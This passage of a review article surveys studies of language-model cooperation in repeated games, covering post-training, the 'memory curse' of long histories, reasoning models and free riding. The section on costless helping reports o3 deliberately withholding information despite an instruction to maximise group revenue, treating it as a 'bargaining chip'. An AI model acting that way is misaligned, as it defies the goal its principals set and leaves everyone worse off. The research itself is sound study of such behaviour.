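The post-trained versions also cooperate less overall when they can see forty rounds. In one of the games, the common-pool game, three players each take a small or a large amount from a shared resource, and each unit is worth less as the group takes more. In another, the volunteer's dilemma, all three players benefit if at least one volunteers, but every volunteer pays a cost. In a third, the traveler's dilemma, two players each name an amount. Both receive the lower amount, but the player who named it also gets a bonus and the other has a penalty deducted, so each is tempted to undercut the other.

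The table shows average cooperation rates across the seven series. The last three columns use a straight-line fit to show how far cooperation falls as the payoffs become less favourable to it.

| Game | Base | SFT | Aligned | Fall, base | Fall, SFT | Fall, Aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Public goods** | 58.2 | 37.7 | 37.0 | 2.9 | 9.8 | 10.5 |
| **Common pool** | 64.9 | 30.6 | 23.5 | 2.6 | 4.6 | 4.2 |
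| **Prisoner's dilemma** | 53.8 | 13.9 | 9.7 | −0.2 | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| **Volunteer's dilemma** | 75.6 | 46.9 | 39.7 | 9.8 | 10.2 | 12.8 |
| **Assurance** | 86.8 | 76.4 | 78.0 | 0.0 | 7.7 | 12.0 |
| **Traveler's dilemma (claim, 0 to 100)** | 39.5 | 67.1 | 61.6 | 1.7 | −0.3 | 2.2 |

Models also cooperate less after post-training in the trust game, in which an investor decides whether to rely on two trustees. The difference is smallest in the assurance game, which is a coordination problem.

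Lower cooperation reduces the group's total score in the public goods game and the prisoner's dilemma, where every contribution raises it. In the volunteer's dilemma, extra volunteers lower the total. Each player's benefit is 4 and each volunteer's cost is 1.5, so the group earns 10.5 points if one player volunteers and 7.5 if all three do. The best rate of volunteering is therefore one third, and the Aligned versions' rate of 39.7 per cent could be better for the group than the base versions' 75.6 per cent, as long as at least one player volunteers in each round.

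In the traveler's dilemma, by contrast, naming a high amount is the cooperative choice, and post-training raised the average claim from 39.5 to 67.1.

### One decision or two hundred rounds

Many evaluations ask a model for a single choice, and by that measure the training after SFT seems to make models slightly more cooperative in several games. In the public goods game, the Aligned versions contributed 8.6 percentage points more often than the SFT versions in a one-off decision, but 0.8 points less often over 200 rounds. Between the one-off decision and the 200 rounds, the difference also fell from +3.5 to −7.1 points in the common-pool game and from +2.7 to −7.3 points in the volunteer's dilemma.

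Only the volunteer's dilemma shows this shift in all seven series, with a 95 per cent interval of −14.7 to −5.1 points. The interval for public goods runs from −27.9 to 9.1, and in the trust game the average shift is in the opposite direction. A one-off test can therefore misrepresent repeated play, but we can't predict the direction of the error in one game from another.

Liu and colleagues gave the SFT and Aligned versions identical records from earlier public goods games, to separate a model's choices from the effects of the history it creates by playing with its copies. Each version chose its contribution once with the record visible and once with it hidden. When the prompt gave a 99 per cent chance of another round, seeing the record lowered contributions by 16.3 points in the SFT versions and 22.0 points in the Aligned versions. When the prompt specified a final round, the reductions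 were 15.7 and 12.0 points.

The final-round result is more informative because keeping the money always pays more in a last round, whatever the others did before. A player concerned only with points would therefore ignore the record, but the models took it into account. However, the test left out the base versions, and the evidence that SFT strengthens the reaction to history comes only from self-play.

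### Later training in one series

NVIDIA has released more intermediate versions of Nemotron-Cascade than the main comparison uses. Its base is Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, and four rounds of reinforcement learning follow the RLHF stage. Liu and colleagues ran all seven versions on a slightly different set of payoffs:

| Version | Latest training | 2 rounds visible | 40 rounds visible | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
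| **Base** | Pretraining | 60.9 | 54.5 | −6.4 |
| **SFT** | Example answers | 56.4 | 45.8 | −10.6 |
| **RLHF** | Human preferences | 58.6 | 38.7 | −19.9 |
| **IFRL** | Following explicit instructions | 67.6 | 55.9 | −11.7 |
| **MathRL** | Mathematics problems | 69.1 | 57.5 | −11.6 |
| **CodeRL** | Programming problems | 63.1 | 55.5 | −7.5 |
| **SWE-RL** | Repairing software | 64.7 | 54.3 | −10.4 |

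Training to follow instructions raised cooperation with forty visible rounds by 17 points, which undid the earlier losses and left the finished model cooperating about as often as the base version in that condition. Its cooperation still falls more than the base version's between two visible rounds and forty, but only because it cooperates more when it sees two. A model can therefore have a stronger memory curse and still cooperate as much as before, or more.

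The main comparison uses the RLHF version, the lowest point in this series, as Nemotron's Aligned version. Using the finished model instead would make the series' K against base about −4 rather than −14. However, this is only one series, and the CodeRL version's decline is indistinguishable from the base version's.

It is unclear why practice in following instructions should restore cooperation. The prompts tell players to maximise their long-run points, so a model that follows this instruction more closely might cooperate more. After this stage, cooperation also barely fell as the payoffs worsened (by 0.8 points, compared with 12.6 after RLHF). A patient player would behave this way if cooperating earned more points in the long run at every payoff tested. By the last stage, however, the fall was back to 12.8 points.

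### Why longer records hurt

*The Memory Curse* examines the decline in seven models, including much larger ones, up to Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-OSS-120B. All seven are post-trained, so the paper can't compare training stages. Copies of each model played the prisoner's dilemma, a public goods game, the traveler's dilemma and a two-player trust game for up to 500 rounds, and could see between 0 and 80 past rounds.

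When models could see eighty past rounds instead of two, cooperation fell by 3 to 85 percentage points in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game. In the other ten, it stayed above 90 per cent. GPT-OSS-120B always cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma if it could see at least one past round, but its cooperation in the trust game fell from 92.7 to 7.3 per cent.

In the trust game, every model cooperated in less than 15 per cent of choices when it saw no history, and more often when it saw two past rounds. Models need some record to reward good behaviour, and a short one lets them resume cooperating after an old defection.

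One possible explanation is that long prompts simply confuse the models. To check this, Liu and colleagues kept 80 rounds in the trust-game prompt but replaced the oldest 78 with invented rounds of mutual cooperation. These are the cooperation rates in per cent:

| Model | 2 real rounds only | 80 real rounds | 78 invented and 2 real |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama-3.3-70B** | 50.8 | 6.9 | 97.4 |
| **Llama-4-Scout-17B** | 45.0 | 2.2 | 87.9 |
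| **Gemma-3-12B** | 51.2 | 9.5 | 84.0 |
| **Mistral-7B** | 37.8 | 34.8 | 45.4 |
| **GPT-OSS-20B** | 28.7 | 3.4 | 36.3 |

Length alone can't explain the curse, since the last two columns use records of the same length. The first column shows that a long record of cooperation makes models more cooperative than a short record of real rounds does. Long memory thus reinforces whatever the record contains. The effect faded quickly as real rounds returned, and with 40 real rounds Gemma-3-12B had fallen to 10.6 per cent.

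This suggests a feedback loop in which one defection provokes another, both stay in the prompt for many rounds, and each new decision starts from a worse record. Pairing a copy that saw two rounds of history with a copy that saw eighty supports this explanation. In the trust game, the Llama-4-Scout copy that saw two rounds cooperated 32.3 per cent of the time, and the copy that saw eighty cooperated 4.2 per cent of the time.

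Written reasoning often makes the decline worse. With 80 visible rounds, cooperation was higher without written reasoning in 17 of the 28 combinations, lower in 4 and the same in 7. In the most extreme case, Llama-3.3-70B cooperated in every trust-game round when the prompt asked for an action without any explanation, compared with 6.9 per cent of rounds when it reasoned first.

Two models were exceptions. Gemma-3-12B never contributed to the public good without reasoning, but did so in 53 per cent of choices with it. GPT-OSS-120B's cooperation in the trust game collapsed with or without written reasoning. It fell from 90.6 to 1.6 per cent without it, though GPT-OSS-120B is a reasoning model and may have reasoned despite being told not to. Some of the answers given without reasoning also look like fixed habits. Gemma's contribution rate was 79 per cent with three visible rounds and zero with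 any other number, which is hard to explain as a strategy.

In the reasoning texts, words about cooperation became rarer as the record grew, falling by 57 per cent in GPT-OSS-20B, while defensive words such as "risk" and "betray" stayed about as common. In the ten combinations where cooperation persisted, a larger share of the counted words concerned the future. These differences in vocabulary may help explain the behaviour, but they could also result from it, because a model whose group is cooperating has more cooperation to write about.

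### Training a model to look ahead

To test the direction of causation, Liu and colleagues trained Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 on forward-looking reasoning. They label this model "base", although it is instruction-tuned. They collected reasoning that six models had written during public goods games and had Llama-3.3-70B score it for attention to the future, coherence and use of the record. After further filtering, 1,751 examples remained. They used LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small set of additional ones.

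| Game | 2 rounds, before | 2 rounds, after | 80 rounds, before | 80 rounds, after | Gain at 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Prisoner's dilemma** | 96.9 | 100.0 | 85.3 | 100.0 | 14.7 |
| **Public goods** | 74.9 | 99.9 | 50.3 | 99.9 | 49.6 |
| **Traveler's dilemma** | 25.2 | 71.0 | 16.6 | 95.9 | 79.3 |
| **Trust game** | 37.8 | 92.1 | 34.8 | 100.0 | 65.2 |

The model was trained only on the public goods game, so the gains in the other games show that the training generalized. The traveler's dilemma is the best evidence that the model learned more than to pick a particular label, because the cooperative option is A0 in the public goods game but A3 in the traveler's dilemma, where A0 is the lowest claim. But the gains in the traveler's dilemma were less reliable, with 12 to 25 per cent of runs still collapsing into undercutting at some history lengths.

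It is less clear that looking ahead caused the gains. Liu and colleagues selected the training examples by reasoning style, not by action, but 98 per cent of the reasoning in that style ended in cooperation. The model may have learned to look ahead, or it may just have learned to cooperate in games. The gains with only two visible rounds fit the second explanation at least as well, because the memory curse had little effect there. Two experiments would help distinguish the explanations: training on cooperative examples that never mention the future, and playing the trained model against a partner that always defects. A model that looks ahead would stop cooperating with such a partner, while one that had only learned to cooperate would continue.

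The experiment raised cooperation sharply using supervised fine-tuning, the same method that precedes most of the added decline in *COOPSHIFT*. This shows that the training examples matter more than the method.

### Is the base models' cooperation real?

The claim that post-training reduces cooperation assumes that the base versions were cooperating. They chose the cooperative option in 54 to 87 per cent of cases on average, depending on the game, but their choices hardly changed with the payoffs. A player indifferent to the outcome would also produce rates around the middle of the scale.

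The averages hide very different models. This table gives contributions to the public good in per cent, with forty visible rounds, and the base versions' claims in the traveler's dilemma:

| Series | Base | SFT | Aligned | Claim, base (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **SmolLM2** | 100 | 38 | 36 | 4 |
| **DeepSeekMath** | 99 | 36 | 4 | 32 |
| **Tülu-3** | 98 | 38 | 30 | 27 |
| **Zephyr** | 48 | 54 | 89 | 32 |
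| **InternLM2** | 37 | 39 | 46 | 37 |
| **Nemotron-Cascade** | 16 | 53 | 41 | 58 |
| **OLMo-3** | 10 | 7 | 13 | 86 |

The average base rate of 58 per cent describes none of these models well. Three base versions almost always contribute, and the fall in the average comes entirely from their series. In the other four series, the Aligned version contributes more than the base version. This pattern is clearest in the public goods game. In the common-pool game, however, all seven Aligned versions show less restraint than their base versions.

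The first five base versions in the table barely responded to incentives. As payoffs worsened, their cooperation fell by no more than 1.5 points in any of the five games where all players have the same role and two options. Only the base versions of OLMo-3 and Nemotron-Cascade responded clearly, with rates of volunteering that fell by 49 and 16 points as the cost rose.

A patient player might cooperate at all of these payoffs when another round is 99 per cent likely, so steady cooperation doesn't prove indifference to the payoffs. But a patient player would also make high claims in the traveler's dilemma. SmolLM2's base version, which contributes to the public good almost every time, makes claims close to the minimum. DeepSeekMath and Tülu-3 also make claims well below 50, the average for random claims.

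A tendency to pick the first option would explain both results. In *The Memory Curse*, the first option, A0, is the cooperative action in the two-action games and the lowest claim in the traveler's dilemma. If *COOPSHIFT* lists its options in the same order, a model that favours A0 will look generous in the two-action games and selfish in the traveler's dilemma. Post-training that weakens this tendency will then lower cooperation in the two-action games and raise claims in the traveler's dilemma, as happened on average. This explanation is plausible because Bin Tareaf got a 58-point swing by reversing two actions. Repeating the games with the options in reverse order would test it.

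Liu and colleagues reply that the base versions write a rationale and choose an action just as the other versions do, and that two of them cooperate less when they see a longer record. One of these is the base version of InternLM2, whose cooperation rate falls by 7.6 points. But its rate stays between about 35 and 46 per cent across the same five games and shows no sign of depending on the payoffs, so the model may just be continuing patterns in the text of the record. Nemotron's base version is better evidence because it responds to payoffs as well as to the record.

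The habit also affects the measure of the memory curse. If a base version cooperates 99 per cent of the time, its record of forty rounds contains almost nothing to retaliate against, so its H is bound to be near zero. In the three series with such base versions, K for Aligned against base averages −14.4 points, compared with −6.3 in the other four. Some of the measured amplification therefore comes from the aligned version responding to the game when the base version did not.

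Some of the apparent amplification from post-training is probably real. In both series whose base versions respond to payoffs, the decline was larger in the post-trained versions than in the base version. OLMo-3 went from a gain of 1.7 points to losses of 13.5 after SFT and 8.9 in the Aligned version. Nemotron-Cascade went from a loss of 6.0 points to losses of 10.9 after SFT and 19.7 in the Aligned version. Two series are weak evidence for a general claim, and neither has a model with more than eight billion parameters. The memory curse also occurs in far larger models, but whether post-training amplifies it in them is untested.

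### Predicting people before and after post-training

A base model that is mediocre at a game may still have learned a lot about how people play it. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, compared 120 pairs of base and post-trained models on how well they predict human choices. They gave each model the record of a game with a human player and measured the probability it assigned to that person's next choice. The games were bargaining, persuasion, price negotiation and two repeated games, one of them the prisoner's dilemma.

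The base model's predictions correlated better with the human choices than the post-trained model's in 213 of 235 valid comparisons. Using the same prompt format for both models reduced this advantage but did not remove it. But in one-off games, the post-trained models were the better predictors about four times as often as the base models, and they also predicted better in the first round of the longer games. The base models' advantage thus appears only when there are earlier rounds to draw on. Shapira and colleagues attribute this to reciprocity and retaliation, which people practise more than they should according to ideal theories of behaviour.

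Base models do use the record when they predict people, so indifference to it can't fully explain how they play. But using the record doesn't make their play cooperative. In self-play, the record comes from copies of the model rather than people, and repeating the usual move may be a good continuation. The comparison also leaves out pairs in which neither model predicted the choices reasonably well, so it provides little evidence about the weakest base models.

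Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, extend the comparison far beyond games. Their Psych-201 dataset contains almost 26 million responses from 208,021 participants in psychological experiments. They measured the probability each model assigned to the response a person gave. Post-training made the fit worse in almost every direct comparison. The effect was small, averaging 0.11 standard deviations for instruction-tuned models and 0.14 for reasoning models.

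Post-trained models may differ from people partly because they are too sure of one answer, while people vary. But post-training also changed which answers the models favour. They picked the most common human response less often than before, and greater certainty alone would not cause that. The gap between models and people was largest in experiments on language and reasoning, so it isn't mainly about cooperation, and a less human-like model need not be less cooperative.

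The gap has also grown in newer models, from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5, even though the base models keep getting better at predicting people. As with cooperation, the direction of the effect depends on the training data. Binz and colleagues also tested Centaur, a model fine-tuned on human choices from an earlier version of the dataset, and found that it predicted people 0.28 standard deviations better on tasks it had not seen.

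## Reasoning training and free riding

In 2025, two research groups reported that reasoning models contribute less to common goods than models that answer directly. One of the groups called the reasoning models free riders.

A free rider could contribute but gains by not doing so. Groups of agents can also fall short because of incompetence or failed coordination. An incompetent agent misreads the rules or leaves out a necessary step. In a coordination failure, such as two hunters who each hunt hare instead of hunting stag together, each agent would contribute if it expected the others to, and none gains by holding back. These causes need different remedies. A bonus for contributing makes free riding less attractive, but it does little for an agent that can't do the task.

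### Giving and punishing in a single round

In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) first tested OpenAI's GPT-4o in a four-player public goods game. Each player either kept 100 points or put them all into a pool that doubled. The prompt set no goal and described strategy, trust and future interaction as uncertain.

GPT-4o contributed in 96 of 100 trials when it answered directly. Li and Shirado then had it list its reasoning steps before answering. Five or six steps cut the contribution rate by about 60 per cent, and with fifteen steps the rate was 33 per cent. In a separate test, they asked GPT-4o to reflect on its first answer, consider the outcomes and answer again, which cut the rate by 57.7 per cent.

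Reasoning training can't explain these drops in cooperation, because GPT-4o's weights never changed. Prompting the model to reason was enough to make it cooperate less. The reflection result is weaker evidence, because a request to reconsider may suggest that the first answer was wrong. Li and Shirado describe a five-step chain of reasoning whose last step included protecting self-interest, which the prompt had not mentioned.

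They then compared four developers' models with and without reasoning, running 100 trials per game. The table includes the dictator game, in which one player divides 100 points with a partner who has no say.

| Model | Points given, dictator game | Cooperation, prisoner's dilemma (%) | Contribution, public goods (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o** | 49.6 | 95 | 96 |
| **o1** | 42.0 | 16 | 20 |
| **Gemini 2.0 Flash** | 47.3 | 96 | 100 |
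| **Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking** | 29.7 | 3 | 2 |
| **DeepSeek-V3** | 48.8 | 3 | 23 |
| **DeepSeek-R1** | 27.6 | 0 | 0 |
| **Claude 3.7 Sonnet** | 41.0 | 100 | 99 |
| **Claude 3.7 Sonnet, extended thinking** | 32.1 | 96 | 93 |

Every reasoning version gave less than its counterpart in all three games, but the size of the drop varied widely. Only Claude was clearly the same model with thinking mode off and on, and its drop was just 4 and 6 points in the two dilemmas. The other pairs may differ in much more than reasoning. DeepSeek-V3, which Li and Shirado class as a non-reasoning model, also defected almost every time in the prisoner's dilemma.

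Punishing someone who breaks a norm makes the punisher worse off and benefits everyone else, so leaving it to others is also a kind of free riding. In one game, a participant had taken points from another, and the model could give up 6 points to remove 30 from the taker. GPT-4o did so in 98 of 100 trials and o1 in 59. Gemini's rate fell from 100% to 81% with reasoning, but DeepSeek's rose from 95% to 100%. Across the three punishment games, reasoning consistently reduced punishment only in the OpenAI and Google models.

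The order of the options may explain part of these results. Option A was the cooperative action in both dilemmas and the punishing action in two of the punishment games. If reasoning weakens a habit of picking the first option, both cooperation and punishment will fall. Bin Tareaf's 58-point swing shows such habits can be strong. However, the habit can't explain the dictator game results, where models name a number, or why GPT-4o rarely punished a partner who had wronged it directly (13 per cent).

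### Repeated play in mixed groups

Li and Shirado also had groups of four models play the public goods game for ten rounds, without telling them how many rounds there would be. The groups covered every possible mix of GPT-4o and o1. All-GPT-4o groups contributed almost every time, whereas all-o1 groups contributed about 20 per cent of the time.

Average earnings were 3,932 points in the all-GPT-4o groups and 740 in the all-o1 groups. These figures appear to be how much more each group earned in total than it would have by keeping every endowment. Each contribution adds 100 points to the group's total, so the maximum of 40 contributions over ten rounds would add 4,000. On that reading, the GPT-4o groups achieved 98 per cent of the possible gain and the o1 groups 18.5 per cent, which matches their contribution rates.

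In groups with two copies of each model, GPT-4o started with a cooperation rate of 95 per cent and o1 with 20 per cent. GPT-4o's rate then fell and o1's rose, but the group's overall rate dropped from 57.5 per cent to below 50. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by free riding on its contributions. But the more copies of o1 a group contained, the less it earned, so o1's advantage depended on having GPT-4o to exploit.

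### Public goods with rewards and punishments

Human groups often sustain contributions by punishing free riders. Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave models the same opportunity in *Corrupted by Reasoning*. Seven agents running the same model played 15 rounds. In each round, an agent joined one of two institutions and then contributed up to 20 tokens to its pool. The pool was multiplied by 1.6 and shared equally among the institution's members. In one institution, members could then spend up to 20 more tokens to reward or punish each other. Each token spent either gave another member one token or took three away.

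Each agent earns 52 tokens a round if everyone contributes fully and nobody uses sanctions, and 40 if nobody contributes. The prompts don't give the agents a goal. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues counted an agent as a free rider when it contributed five tokens or fewer.

| Model | Mean contribution (of 20) | Free riding (%) | Joined sanctioning institution (%) | Tokens earned per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
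| **Llama-3.3-70B** | 18.7 | 0 | 99.6 | 46.8 |
| **GPT-4o-mini** | 14.9 | 0 | 58.9 | 41.4 |
| **DeepSeek-V3** | 14.3 | 0 | 98.5 | 45.7 |
| **GPT-4o** | 13.7 | 0 | 97.5 | 48.1 |
| **o3-mini, high effort** | 12.6 | 29.5 | 70.5 | 37.0 |
| **o3-mini, medium effort** | 11.1 | 0 | 100 | 41.5 |
| **o3-mini, low effort** | 9.3 | 7.2 | 42.9 | 43.7 |
| **o1-preview** | 9.2 | 51.4 | 47.6 | 43.5 |
| **o1-mini** | 5.4 | 69.3 | 28.0 | 39.8 |

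Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues class the first four models as traditional rather than reasoning models, and all four built up or sustained high contributions. Llama's average was slightly above the 18.3 tokens that people contributed in the original human experiment. Among the reasoning models, o1-mini reduced its contributions to zero, and it described this in its written reasons as the way to maximise its own payoff. At low and medium effort, o3-mini contributed roughly the same moderate amount whatever happened. o1-preview and high-effort o3-mini switched back and forth between cooperating and defecting.

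o3-mini's average contribution rose with each increase in reasoning effort, so its results don't fit a simple pattern of more reasoning leading to more free riding. At high effort it contributed almost as much as GPT-4o, yet it earned less than it would have if nobody had contributed, probably because of punishment. A punishment destroys four tokens, while a reward only moves one token from one agent to another, and high-effort o3-mini used more punishments per reward than any other model. The results for high-effort o3-mini and o1-preview each come from a single run, while the others average five runs.

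All the reasoning models in this experiment are from OpenAI, so the results can't separate the effect of reasoning training in general from the effect of OpenAI's version of it.

### Does the gap persist in newer models?

Both papers tested models that were current in early 2025, and experiments on later models do not show the same consistent gap. In *CoopEval*, where the prompt told every model to maximise its own points, Gemini 3 Flash defected in one-round dilemmas whether reasoning was on or off. The Instruct version of Qwen3-30B, which the researchers class as a non-reasoning model, also defected. They speculate that developers now train all their models on reasoning traces, including those that answer directly.

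GPT-4o was the exception, cooperating about half the time in most of the dilemmas but keeping its endowment about 80 per cent of the time in the public goods game. In Li and Shirado's version, it had contributed 96 per cent of the time. *CoopEval* both gave it a selfish goal and asked it to reason first, so either change could explain the difference.

Reasoning made little difference in repeated games either. On a scale where 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates, Gemini 3 Flash averaged 0.63 with reasoning and 0.65 without it. Affonso found that Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 39 to 40 per cent of the time both with and without reasoning. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the rates were 26.5 per cent with reasoning and 28.5 per cent without it. Across all 25 models, a model's developer was a better predictor of cooperation than its reasoning ability.

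Newer reasoning models can also be more cooperative than older models without reasoning. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, de Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026) had models play a 20-round prisoner's dilemma against scripted partners. With a generous partner, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 cooperated 91 per cent of the time, compared with 74 per cent for Claude 3.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o in a separate experiment. The two generations also differ in data, scale and preference training, and only the newer models had to explain every choice in the main runs.

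De Melo and colleagues also used a "harmony game", in which cooperating earns more whatever the partner does. The newer models always cooperated, while the older ones did so only about 60 per cent of the time. Defecting in this game is a mistake rather than free riding. The older models' cooperation rates in the prisoner's dilemma may therefore be a weaker measure of their willingness to make sacrifices than they appear.

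### When helping costs nothing

In a social dilemma, a selfish agent has a reason not to cooperate. Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, removed that reason and still found large failures of cooperation. Ten copies of a model worked for 20 rounds on tasks that each required four pieces of information. At the start, only one agent had each piece, and a public directory showed which one. Agents could request and send pieces without limit or cost, and senders kept a copy. The prompt told them to cooperate and to maximise the whole system's revenue.

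The best policy is simply to ask for every missing piece, answer every request and submit each task once it is complete. An agent can request a piece in one round and submit the finished task in the next, so ten agents with two tasks each can complete about 10 × 2 × 20/2 = 200 tasks in 20 rounds. A program following this policy averaged 204. OpenAI's o3 reached 17 per cent of that total and the smaller o3-mini reached 50 per cent, although both are reasoning models.

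To separate unwillingness from inability, Yadav and colleagues automated one side of the exchange at a time. In one condition, software sent all the requests, and the agents only had to answer them and submit finished tasks. A low score then points to withholding. In the other, software answered every request truthfully, so agents only had to ask for what they needed and submit. A low score there points to incompetence. These are the scores as percentages of the program's total:

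| Model | Nothing automated | Requests automated | Answers automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| **o3** | 17 | 15 | 95 |
| **o3-mini** | 50 | 17 | 92 |
| **GPT-5-mini** | 39 | 19 | 95 |
| **DeepSeek-R1** | 46 | 70 | 75 |
| **Gemini 2.5 Pro** | 79 | 99 | 89 |
| **Gemini 2.5 Flash** | 30 | 86 | 26 |
| **Claude Sonnet 4** | 65 | 91 | 80 |
| **GPT-4.1-mini** | 6 | 30 | 14 |

There is strong evidence that o3 withheld information deliberately. It did nearly perfectly when it didn't have to rely on other copies for answers, so it could clearly request information and submit tasks. The agents also wrote private thoughts each round, and 39 per cent of o3's explicitly mentioned withholding or bargaining, including one that called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip". None of Gemini 2.5 Pro's or Claude Sonnet 4's thoughts did. Gemini 2.5 Flash, unlike o3, shared information readily but was poor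 at requesting it and submitting tasks.

The evidence of unwillingness is much weaker for o3-mini. Automating its requests should have helped or made no difference, but its score fell by two thirds. Agents in that condition still had to submit their own tasks, and the share of completable tasks that o3-mini submitted fell from 95 to 61 per cent, so its low score partly reflects incompetence. Yadav and colleagues also analysed its private thoughts in runs where it averaged just 27 completed tasks, and only 0.1 per cent of those thoughts mentioned withholding or bargaining.

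Withholding a piece in this environment saves the sender nothing, so it is not strictly free riding. Over 20 rounds, though, an agent could gain by demanding something in return, if the others gave in. That would make o3's bargaining understandable for a selfish agent, but the bargaining went against the instruction and left every copy worse off.

Yadav and colleagues tried three remedies:

| Model | Tasks completed, original | With explicit rules | With a sharing bonus | With less visible information |
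|---|---|---|---|---|
| **o3** | 34 | 63 | 100 | 42 |
| **o3-mini** | 103 | 129 | 123 | 133 |
| **GPT-5-mini** | 79 | 157 | 137 | 117 |
| **DeepSeek-R1** | 94 | 166 | 137 | 118 |
| **Claude Sonnet 4** | 132 | 140 | 126 | 112 |

One remedy was a set of rules that stated the best policy. Another was a bonus that paid the sender a tenth of a task's value for each piece shared, which nearly tripled o3's output. The last remedy hid other agents' revenues, public messages and the agent's own earlier thoughts. It helped most models but may have hurt Claude Sonnet 4, perhaps because it removed useful signals of progress.

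Yadav and colleagues interpret the gains from explicit rules as evidence that the rules made up for incompetence. But one rule was to send information to anyone who asked for it, which also addresses withholding. GPT-5-mini, which scored 95 per cent when software answered its requests, doubled its output with the rules. Telling a model to share can therefore work even when its main problem is not a lack of skill.

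### Negotiations without agreement

A negotiation can fail even when nobody is free riding. In *Diversity Without Fidelity* (Andric, 2026), five agents negotiated a regulation for up to 15 turns, and an authority decided anything left unresolved. The study used three scenarios and four models: Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.2. Without a structured notebook, 314 of 315 negotiations failed to reach agreement, including all 135 with reasoning on and 179 of the 180 with it off.

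In these results, reasoning didn't help agents reach agreement. GPT-5.2 with reasoning made a counterproposal on every turn. DeepSeek with reasoning was far more flexible. In a scenario about emergency power cuts, its agents softened their positions in 93 per cent of negotiations, but none of these ended in agreement. The results can't show whether reasoning makes agreement less likely, because agents almost never agreed without it either.

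When agents kept private notes on concessions and open issues, 141 of 180 negotiations succeeded. Giving them a ready-made summary of each party's concessions did not help, nor did free-form private reflection or notebooks for tracking other things, such as the general state of the process. Removing the word "concessions" from the headings made little difference, so the benefit came from what the agents tracked. In the one usable test of notes combined with reasoning, DeepSeek reached agreement in 12 of 15 negotiations, compared with 14 of 15 with notes alone, so reasoning is compatible with agreement, at least for that model.

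Andric ran simple scripted negotiators under the same rules. Negotiators scripted to concede more as the deadline approached reached agreement in 14 of 15 negotiations. Those scripted to concede only after another had done so never reached agreement, because they all waited for someone else to move. This resembles a coordination failure. DeepSeek's negotiations followed a similar course, which suggests that they went wrong for the same reason. The scenarios assign no payoffs to the outcomes, so there is no way to tell whether an agent gained by holding out.

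### Why reasoning might lower contributions

Reasoning models may treat games like the problems they were trained on, which have one correct answer. The textbook answer to a one-round prisoner's dilemma is to defect. This explanation fits the newer models' behaviour in the harmony game, where they always cooperate, which is the textbook answer. It doesn't fit o3's failure to share, because sharing was plainly the right answer to the instruction it received.

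Comparisons between training stages give the explanation mixed support. In *COOPSHIFT*, DeepSeekMath almost stopped contributing to the public good after reinforcement learning on mathematics, but Nemotron-Cascade's mathematics stage barely changed average cooperation. Li and Shirado suggest that reasoning techniques may also carry over a zero-sum outlook from programs designed to win at poker, but their experiments don't test this.

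Prompts that invite models to maximise their own payoff affect how much they cooperate. In *CoopEval*, defecting in a single round was the best way to follow the instructions, so it is weak evidence of what the same models would do without a selfish goal. Framing also affects cooperation. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026), prompts that emphasised differences between the players instead of similarities reduced cooperation.

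However, a selfish instruction can't explain the original gap. Li and Shirado found it with prompts that set no goal, as did Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, and o3 withheld information even when told to maximise the group's revenue. A weaker version of the explanation is still plausible. A model may infer from any game scored in points that it should maximise its own points, and reasoning first gives it more opportunity to adopt that goal. This would fit GPT-4o's unprompted concern for self-interest and Liu and colleagues' finding that removing written reasoning often weakens the memory curse.

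Differences other than reasoning probably account for much of the variation in how models cooperate. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 are both reasoning models, but Gemini completed nearly five times as many tasks in the costless-helping experiment. De Melo and colleagues found that in the last round with a generous partner, Claude Sonnet 4.6 always cooperated and GPT-5.2 always defected. The largest gaps in Li and Shirado's table, 76 to 98 points, are between separately released models, whereas turning on thinking in Claude changed cooperation by at most 6 points. The main exception is GPT-4o, whose cooperation changed much more when it was prompted to reason.

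These small effects of thinking mode are evidence against written reasoning as a general cause of free riding, but reasoning training could still be a cause, because a model keeps what it learned from that training when thinking is off. When De Melo and colleagues reduced the newer models' thinking budgets, the models still did better in the harmony game than the previous generation, which suggests such a lasting effect. Comparing the Think and Instruct versions of Olmo 3, which share a base model, would test this more closely.

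## How models respond to a partner's conduct and identity

Models with the same cooperation rate can respond to their partners in different ways. If a scripted partner cooperates in half of its rounds, a model will cooperate about half the time whether it copies the partner's last move, does the opposite or chooses at random, but only copying gives a partner a reason to cooperate.

A model shows direct reciprocity if it treats partners according to how they have treated it, and indirect, or reputation-based, reciprocity if it treats them according to how they have treated others. It shows unconditional compliance if it keeps cooperating whatever the partner does, so the partner can defect without retaliation.

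Affonso measured how often models cooperated straight after a partner's cooperation and straight after a defection. These are some of the rates, in per cent:

| Model | After cooperation | After defection |
|---|---|---|
| **Claude Opus 4.6** | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| **Gemini 3 Flash** | 83.6 | 0.3 |
| **GPT-4.1** | 72.2 | 1.5 |
| **Llama-3.3-70B** | 14.3 | 22.2 |
| **GPT-5 Mini** | 10.5 | 2.8 |
| **GPT-5 Nano** | 2.1 | 1.0 |

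Llama-3.3-70B cooperates slightly more often after its partner defects, which no standard strategy recommends. Affonso classes Claude and GPT-4.1 as strict reciprocators (tit-for-tat) and the Gemini 3 models as grudge-holders (grim trigger), but cooperation rates right after a defection can't really separate the two types, because both strategies defect at that point. They differ only once the partner returns to cooperating, when tit-for-tat cooperates again and grim trigger keeps defecting.

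### Generous and extortionate partners

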